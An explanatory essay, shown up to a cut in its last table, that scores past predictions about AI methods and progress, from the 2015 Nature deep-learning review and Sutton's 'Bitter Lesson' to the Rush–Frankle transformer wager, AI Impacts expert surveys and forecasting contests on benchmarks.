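Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, reviewed the field in "Deep Learning", published in *Nature* in May 2015. They closed the review with four expectations about methods.

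"Deep learning", the 2015 review by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, predicted that unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term, because people and animals learn mostly by observing. This was a very good prediction, since nearly every success of deep learning at the time relied on labelled data, and three years later pretraining on unlabelled text began to dominate work on language. The reasoning held up less well, because the breakthrough came from training on text rather than from observing the world.

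"Deep learning", a 2015 review in Nature, predicted that much of the progress in vision would come from combining convolutional networks with recurrent networks that used reinforcement learning to decide where to look next. The main advances came instead from residual networks, which appeared later that year, and then from transformers, both of which process the whole image at once. The nearest match arrived in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning about it, but o3 was not a recurrent network, and vision had already improved enormously by other means.

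"Deep learning", a 2015 review by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, predicted that recurrent networks would get much better at understanding sentences and documents once they learned to attend to one part at a time. Attention did turn out to be the key ingredient, and Bengio was well placed to know, having helped to introduce it the year before. But the transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and dropped the recurrent network, which the three had assumed would stay. They also wrote that deep learning would have a large impact on language within the next few years, which was about right.

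Finally, they thought that major progress would ultimately come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning, and that operations on large vectors would have to replace rules for manipulating symbols. Reasoning models fit the first prediction. The second is harder to judge, because these models compute with vectors but do much of their reasoning by writing out words.

Faulting a review article for naming recurrent networks would be a bit unfair, because they were the best systems available for sequences in 2015 and a natural way to make a general idea concrete. Even so, a laboratory that took that detail literally would have spent its money on the wrong architecture.

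### Hinton on backpropagation, 2017

Hinton soon became much more radical. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the procedure he had helped popularize in the 1980s, and that he favored throwing it all away and starting again. He argued that people clearly don't need so much labelled data, and suspected that learning without labels would mean getting rid of backpropagation.

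Within a year of this forecast, OpenAI's first GPT (2018) learned from unlabelled text, but it still used backpropagation. Every leading language model since has also been trained that way.

Hinton was also working on an alternative to the standard image network, which he published with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in October 2017 as *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. A capsule outputs a vector whose length stands for the probability that something is present and whose direction describes its properties, such as its angle and size. To make the length behave like a probability, the network rescales the capsule's total input s:

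v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) × (s / ‖s‖)

An input of length 3 becomes an output of length 0.9, and an input of length 0.5 becomes 0.2. Each capsule for a part then predicts the position of the whole object. The network strengthens the connections whose predictions agree, so a nose and a mouth count as a face only if they predict the same position for it.

The capsule network had an excellent error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its error rate was 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were already below 5%. Its repeated rounds of routing were also slow on hardware built for large matrix multiplications. Capsules never became competitive on large problems, and they still relied on backpropagation to learn their weights.

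Hinton wanted students to question what he had taught them, and he did not present his doubts as a forecast with a deadline. Networks still need far more examples than people do, which was the problem that bothered him. In 2023 he publicly changed his mind and said backpropagation might be a better learning procedure than whatever the brain uses.

### Two readings of history, 2019

In January 2019 *MIT Technology Review* published Karen Hao's analysis of 16,625 abstracts from the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a server for research papers. Words connected with logic and rules had become rarer since the 1990s, neural networks had taken off in the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning was growing fast. The article also described a longer pattern in which a different technique had led the field each decade, such as neural networks in the 1960s and support vector machines in the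 2000s. It suggested that the era of deep learning might also end.

Nothing has replaced deep learning so far. The evidence for the argument was weak, since one leading technique per decade gives only about half a dozen cases, and the abstracts could only show what researchers were already writing about. But the article's prediction was qualified with "may", and the 2020s are not over. The rise of reinforcement learning also turned out to be important, though it happened within deep learning, as a way to train reasoning models and agents.

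Two months later, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. In "The Bitter Lesson" he argued that search and learning, which can use ever more computation, eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of chess, speech or vision. Researchers find this bitter because building in their knowledge usually helps at first.

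Sutton's essay probably did more than any other prediction from these years to point people in a useful direction. GPT-3 appeared 14 months later and was largely a bigger version of an existing design. However, the essay named no architecture or date, which made it very hard to refute, and it did not mention pretraining on text. Many readers took it as a forecast of large language models, but Sutton thinks its lesson counts against them. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models depend heavily on knowledge that people have written down, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. That prediction has yet to be tested.

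### LeCun on language models, since 2022

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, agrees with Sutton that language models are not the way to human-level intelligence, but for a different reason. He thinks text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. He said no text states this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move. He was clearly wrong about this example, although developers can easily train models on an example once it is famous.

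A second argument, from his talks in 2023, concerns long answers. Suppose that each token carries an independent chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, and no error could be corrected, the chance of a correct answer would be 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument wrongly assumes that a model can't notice and correct a mistake. DeepSeek's reasoning model became more accurate as its solutions got longer. A weaker version of the argument still holds, since agents fail more often on longer tasks.

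In a June 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", LeCun proposed a system that watches video and learns to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel. It would plan by comparing the predicted consequences of different actions. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds such systems.

The general claim that language models are a dead end has no deadline and could be right even if they keep improving for years. LeCun made a testable version in January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said the current approach would last three to five years, and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. Language models are still at the centre of the leading systems in 2026, so the evidence so far is against him, but the five years don't end until January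 2030.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet on whether another architecture would replace the transformer. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". The bet is still open.

Rush explained why he bet on "No" in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he concluded that nothing essential had changed. Meanwhile, S4, a state space model conceptually similar to a recurrent network, was doing well on various tasks. He also made the bet partly because he was optimistic that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new.

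By October 2022 he expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid risky changes to the design. Chip makers also adapt their hardware to transformers, which makes any alternative harder to try. Even a better architecture could lose because research is organised this way. So far these arguments look sound. TheSequence's June newsletter article *Transformers or Not?* (2026) still calls the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI and attributes this to how smoothly it improves with more data and computation.

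The term "Transformer-like" is ambiguous. Some leading hybrids, such as Kimi K3, have more recurrent layers than attention layers, so by layer count they could be called mostly something else. But they still use attention for some of their computation, so they are plainly descendants of the 2017 Transformer design.

The wager's short proposition does not settle this, but other forecasting questions show how much the result depends on the rule used. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, counts a network as a transformer if it passes information between tokens mainly through attention. The question counts linear attention, so a model with many linear attention layers would easily qualify. The same model would fail if the judge classed those layers as recurrent. There is no clear mathematical boundary between the two categories,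 because some state space models can be rewritten as a form of linear attention.

A trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that mirrors the wager, reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts and being told that they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid of transformer and state space layers, but got no answer there. In the podcast, Rush was unsure whether diffusion models that consist mostly of attention layers count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

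"Most benchmarked tasks" is also hard to judge. Closed models lead many benchmarks, and their developers publish little about the designs, so the two men may have to rely on hints. When several models have saturated a benchmark, there may be no clear leader. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* avoids some of these problems by resolving to "Yes" if the case is too close to call.

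| Source | Date of reading | Chance that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 17 August 2025 | 56% |
| Metaculus | 22 November 2025 | 98% |
| Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 64% |

The 98% comes from *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus that drew 19 forecasters. Manifold had roughly 130 traders. Both groups are small, but the gap between their forecasts is still striking because the two questions have nearly the same wording. Manifold's traders may be allowing for a dispute over whether hybrids count as "Transformer-like", and they have little reason to tie up play money for months to correct a price. On an ordinary reading of that term, the Metaculus figure seems more accurate, and Frankle will very probably win.

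Rush would still have been partly right, because recurrent layers did return to leading models. But they were added to the transformer rather than replacing it, which doesn't count under the terms of the wager.

### What researchers believed as a group

Well-known researchers may not represent the field, and surveys offer a check. In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed with contested statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. They analysed answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Of this sample, 73% were academics and 58% were in the United States. People most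 often heard about the survey through Twitter.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Private firms will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 82% | under 67% |
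| A text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The 30-point gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Researchers believed that about half of their colleagues accepted Sutton's view, but few accepted a strong form of it. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of assumptions built in by experts. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose better problem formulation and task design, making it the most common answer. Only 12% had guessed that it would come first.

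Someone who expected rapid gains from scaling could sensibly reject the statement, because it covered any important problem and any resources that might exist this century. The 17% figure therefore does not show that the field was wrong. The answers do suggest that most NLP researchers were looking to other methods for progress shortly before larger models, with training on human feedback, transformed their field. Their hopes for task design have held up better than this suggests, because rewarding a model for checkable answers is arguably a new way to formulate the problem.

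In the survey, 61% of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science of the last 50 years. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to fit that description. The large models of 2026 don't obviously fit it either.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers a related question for its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel's report, AAAI (2025), came out that March. The survey sampled 475 people, 67% of whom worked in universities and 19% in companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely"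 or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system as capable as a person across most tasks. More than 60% thought human-like reasoning would require symbolic methods, which work with explicit symbols and rules.

The question covered all current approaches, though headlines often reported the result as a verdict on language models. The answers are also nearly impossible to score, because the question gave no date and "scaling up current approaches" is vague when the approaches keep changing. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model only six months before the report. A respondent who expected AGI to come from a bigger transformer with one new stage of training could have answered either way. The 76% figure is best read as a widespread belief that current approaches lack something, without agreement on what.

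### Choosing between two ideas

A more direct test is to give researchers two specific methods and ask which works better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared the two methods on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. At least one method in each test pair was published after 1 June 2024.

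For the comparison with people, the team recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. Two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance.

The experts did not share much of an intuition either. An individual answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

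The team's program combined GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs, with a tool for retrieving earlier papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got 51.9%. A prediction counted as right only if the program chose correctly with the two ideas in both orders, so pure guessing would score about 25%. Training the model to write out its reasoning first did not improve its accuracy, and the most accurate version gives no reasons for its predictions.

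The program got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22, a lead that Wen and colleagues describe as large. With so few pairs, though, each percentage is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction. The experts may well be somewhat better than chance, and the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, reached 60%. The program's result on the full test set is much more certain, but nobody tested people on that set.

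The program was also tested on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas that other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. It was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) studies the same task with much smaller models, of 8 billion parameters, and pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.

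The experts were choosing between techniques that someone had thought worth publishing or using as a baseline, so the differences were often small. Picking out the transformer among the ideas of 2017 might have been easier, because its advantage was larger. But the experts had a full description of both ideas and only had to say which one had won. Someone forecasting the methods of the next decade has no such descriptions and no pair of options to choose between.

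### Directions, techniques and dates

| Forecast | General direction | Particular technique | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 2012 | Right about world knowledge and data, wrong so far about embodiment | None named | None; his example took about ten years |
| Efros, 2014 | Right | Any label-free method | About four years too early |
| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015 | Mostly right | Attention right, recurrent networks wrong | "Next few years" for language, about right |
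| Hinton, 2017 | Right about learning without labels | Wrong about backpropagation and capsules | None |
| *MIT Technology Review*, 2019 | Wrong so far about deep learning, right about reinforcement learning | None named | The 2020s, still open |
| Sutton, 2019 | Right so far | None named | None |
| LeCun, since 2022 | Open | Open | By January 2030 |
| Rush, 2022 | Partly right, through hybrids | Probably wrong | 1 January 2027 |

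Researchers foresaw directions more often than techniques, and they rarely gave dates. The record on directions is a little less impressive than the table suggests. Efros, Hinton and the *Nature* review all get credit for the same insight, that learning without labels would matter, but the idea was common in the small community they came from. Directions are also vague, which makes them easier to get right. "Learning without labels" covers dozens of techniques, most of which went nowhere, and a prediction without a deadline can only come true or remain open.

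Both mistaken forecasts about technique combined a sound idea with a wrong assumption about which existing methods would last. "Deep learning," the 2015 *Nature* review, expected attention to improve recurrent networks, but transformers later used attention without recurrence. Hinton suggested that learning without labels would mean abandoning backpropagation, but models that learn this way are still trained with it.

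An important technique can be hard to recognise even after it exists. Rush was building translation software when the transformer appeared, saw at once that it was useful, and wrote a widely read guide to it. He said in 2022 that he could not have foreseen how important it would become in the rest of machine learning. Several of the earlier forecasters expected learning without labels to succeed, but none predicted that guessing the next word of ordinary text would be the task that brought it to the centre of the field.

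## What AI researchers predicted in surveys, and what happened

Researchers who guessed at future methods rarely gave dates. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been asking researchers for dates, mostly for AI capabilities rather than methods. Some of those dates have passed, so some of the answers can be scored.

### Who answered

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. It writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at leading AI research venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 they have been five conferences and a journal.

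| Survey | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 10% |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts then removed almost a quarter of those replies because the invitations had gone to the wrong people.

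With response rates this low, the results could be misleading if people with unusual views were more likely to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers pay respondents and send many reminders to reduce this risk. For the same reason, their 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also checked who had not replied. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to take part, and they expected human-level machines earlier, so a perfectly representative sample would have given slightly earlier dates.

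The leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so the 2024 survey probably includes too few of the researchers who see the newest systems first.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey's best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two forms of the question. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years form, they give the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

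As a group, respondents gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability, though someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way. In 2016, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question, which asked for a year, was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance in 40 years. The other respondents, asked for the chance within 40 years, gave a median of 30%. The gap remained in 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw medians as a 50% chance within 20 years when respondents were asked for a year, but 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 when they were asked for a probability. Asking for a probability instead of a year thus moved the date for a 50% chance from 2043 to 2063.

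To combine these answers, AI Impacts first turns each person's three points into a full curve, Fᵢ(t), which gives the chance that person i assigns to HLMI by year t. It uses the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves, and picks the one with the smallest squared distance from the three stated probabilities. It then averages the curves of all N respondents, year by year:

F(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

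The headline date is the year in which F, the average probability, reaches 50%. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 95%, 45% and 10%, the average is 50% and the combined date is 2050, although none of them gave a 50% chance for that year. Averaging the years directly would be useless. On a related question about the automation of all occupations, the average number of years until a 50% chance was about 784,000, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

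A gamma curve has only two adjustable values, so it often misses one of the three points. One respondent put the chance after 150 years at 90%, but it was 99.98% on the fitted curve. Adamczewski found that these errors hardly affect the combined result. Taking the median of the curves instead of their mean has a large effect, and he has very little confidence that either choice is better.

### Scoring 32 milestones from 2016

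HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the laboratories' extra year, he compared public achievements up to that month with the forecasts for five and a half years. He estimated each milestone's probability by eye and added the probabilities up:

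4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9.4

The experts had therefore expected about 9 milestones, and Levermore judged that 10 had happened. He was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

For the Brier score he used a cruder rule, rounding each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed. The experts gave a 10% chance of AI writing simple Python programs within 3 years and 50% within 10, so after 5.5 years their forecast counted as 10%. AI had reached that milestone, so the forecast's penalty was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Forecasts that had not yet reached their 10% date also counted as 10%.

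The score was 0.19. After readers challenged him, Levermore changed two judgements, and the revised version for Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where he worked, gives 0.21. He decided that no program had quite beaten the best human StarCraft players, but this left the score unchanged because that forecast counted as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. The increase came from his decision to reclassify the milestone of explaining moves in a computer game as met, partly because ChatGPT had explained its own Scrabble moves to him.

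He also tested whether the experts' forecasts were too early or too late overall by multiplying or dividing all their forecast times by 1.5. For example, multiplying would move a milestone's even chance from four years to six.

| Forecasts | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Dates as given | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.5 times closer | 0.26 | 0.29 |

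Both shifts made the forecasts worse, so the experts had the general pace about right. They were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the experts' score. Separating likelier milestones from less likely ones improved the experts' score by about 0.021, mostly because of one confident forecast about poker, but imperfect calibration worsened it by 0.018.

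Levermore judges the experts a bit more favorably. He reassigned their dates to the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would move fastest. However, that score came from a single random reassignment, and the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27.

Six milestones happened after the experts had given each a 10% chance, and these account for over 70% of the experts' total penalty for forecasting errors. Five of the six involve language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Progress in game playing and robotics was slower than the experts had expected.

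Levermore thought he had probably counted too few milestones, because laboratories may have reached some without announcing them, and a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. He also thought that rounding down was unfair to the experts, but it made almost no difference, since linear interpolation between the stated years gives about 0.22. He found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over five years also do so over forty, which matters more for HLMI.

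### The same questions in 2022

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a new group about the same milestones, and only about 6% of them had taken part before. Scott Alexander compared the two sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk.

He read the 2016 results much as Levermore did. His list of achieved milestones matches Levermore's revised list, except that he also counts high-school history essays, which the experts had expected in 2023. By his count, the experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 10-to-90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would master the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it did not.

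The 2022 group did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median forecast and none came later, and the group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some of the milestones had already happened before the survey. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median answer for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, whose median forecasts ranged from four to ten years.

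Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task's difficulty, regardless of when they were asked. If an event happens in 2023, someone who always answers "about six years" would be off by about one year in 2016 and about five in 2022. The expected dates did move later in the six years between the surveys, by a median of three years, half the shift that always giving the same number of years would produce.

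The numbers also look like guesses. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five. AI had already mastered poker but not laundry in 2022, yet the median answer for both was five years. Alexander found that the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

He concluded in a comment on Levermore's post that the 2016 group had probably been lucky. That goes a little far, because the habitual answer of "five to ten years" was somewhat informative in 2016, when the right answer for many language tasks was about six. But the 2022 results make it hard to treat the earlier score as proof of skill. They also count against the idea that experts at least know the current state of their field. Many respondents worked on narrow problems and may not have followed poker programs.

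### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

The ten-year period ended in 2026 for the fifteen milestones that researchers had given an even chance of being met within that time. AI had met six of them by early 2023, more than three years before the period ended. If the forecasts were well calibrated, seven or eight of the fifteen would be met in time, so one or two more would have been enough to match them.

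A few individual cases show how differently the forecasts turned out. The years in the table are the 2016 medians.

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2021–22 | Met in 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | Met in 2021 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Still unmet in early 2023 |
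| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2018 | 2021–22 | 2026 | Still unmet in early 2023 |
| Match the top entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | Met by 2025 |

The poker forecast was exactly right. The Python milestone came five years before its even-odds date, which is an ordinary result, since the experts gave it a 10% chance of coming by 2019. The Angry Birds forecast was clearly too early, because the 90% date had passed without AI reaching the milestone. For laundry, robots had missed only the even-odds date when Levermore and Alexander checked.

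The Putnam forecast was much further off than any of these. The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates with twelve problems that require full proofs. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The 2016 experts had given less than a 10% chance of this happening before 2031. The 2022 group, whose forecasts were too late for nearly everything else, had moved the even-odds date from 2051 to 2027.

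The 2016 survey also used the fixed-years form, in which people stated the chance of each milestone within ten years. Those answers also fell due in 2026, and their scores can be quite different. Respondents asked when there would be an even chance of a computer writing a song good enough for the US Top 40 gave a median of ten years, while those asked for the chance within ten years put it at 27.5%. The Brier penalty for the first group is 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met in time, while the second group's is 0.53 if it is met and 0.08 if it is not. Levermore's favourable score covers only the fixed-probabilities answers, so it reflects the form of the questions as much as the experts' accuracy.

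The second form gave later dates than the first for five of the ten milestones Levermore looked at, the same result for three, and earlier dates for two. AI Impacts, however, described later dates as the consistent pattern.

### Every task and every occupation

Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asks about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years in which the combined curves reach 50%:

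| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 appeared in between. A separate survey from late 2019, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also produced a date of 2060. They had resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

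The forecast date for HLMI then moved twelve years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts changed whom it invited for the 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), so the comparison with 2022 is not exact. For the 2024 survey, it invited researchers from the same six venues, and the date moved another five years earlier. Over the whole series, the forecast time until HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed between the first and last surveys, and the other 19 come from researchers forecasting an earlier date.

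The occupation dates are very hard to reconcile with the HLMI dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the survey forecast for it is at least half a century later. The combination method does not explain this gap, which also appears in the raw answers from 2016. With identical wording about probabilities, the median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 100 years for all occupations.

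According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but thinks the definitions and the phrasing may both contribute. One difference is that respondents reach the question about all occupations after estimating dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon or lorry driver, which may make it easier to imagine a job that resists automation. "Every task" is more abstract, and some respondents may read it as "most tasks".

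Alexander's explanation is that most respondents have no settled view and form one while reading the question. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". Many AI survey respondents had built a vision program or a robot arm and might never have considered when machines would do everything.

On this reading, neither column of the table is the researchers' real forecast. Journalists mostly quote the HLMI date, as Adamczewski found, and this makes the field look more confident of early arrival than its answers justify. He combined both questions into one curve for 2023, using medians:

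| Method, 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the older method gives 2110 for occupations, compared with the published 2116. Even the combined curve hides a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the respondents give full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter give it more than 60%. For occupations alone, estimates for the late 21st century cluster near 0% and near 100%.

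The changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical. After 2022, the forecast for HLMI moved 17 years earlier and the forecast for occupations moved 66 years earlier. Researchers very likely came to expect advanced AI much sooner. Their answers are much weaker evidence of whether they expect it in the 2040s or the 2090s, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

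### The open mathematics problem

The 2024 survey also asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This is another inconsistency, since the same survey's forecast for HLMI was 2042, and HLMI would include solving such problems.

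In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds. On 24 October, Benjamin Todd wrote that the solution seemed to be right but had not yet been formally validated, which could take several years. The Clay Institute's rules require publication and then at least two years in which mathematicians come to accept the result.

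If the proof holds, the event came 28 years before the median date. That alone does not refute a median forecast, and some respondents may have given 2026 a reasonable chance. Other experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly LEAP panel in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

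The respondents answered in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Solving hard problems with known answers also looked quite different from discovering something new. Todd had expected a larger gap between these two abilities, and put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

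There is evidence besides Navier–Stokes that researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2016 they gave AI a 10% chance of proving new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but referees must judge whether a theorem belongs in a top journal, and they have had only weeks to look at the manuscripts.

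## How forecasting contests and expert panels have scored

AI Impacts pays researchers to answer its survey, regardless of how accurate their answers are. Forecasting contests reward accuracy with prize money or a place in a public ranking, and mostly concern figures that anyone can look up later. If researchers do badly in surveys because they answer in a hurry and have nothing at stake, contests should produce better forecasts. Five exercises offer some evidence on this, though they differ widely in who took part and how far ahead they forecast.

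### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate predictions. The contest covered four benchmarks: MATH and MMLU, which Steinhardt's research group had helped create; Something Something v2, which tests whether a system recognises actions in short videos; and a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with small changes designed to fool a network. Forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best score on each benchmark at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes, with more money for the later dates. Forecasters gave a probability distribution over possible scores, and Hypermind paid them by a rule that, like the Brier score, made reporting their true beliefs the best strategy.

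| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

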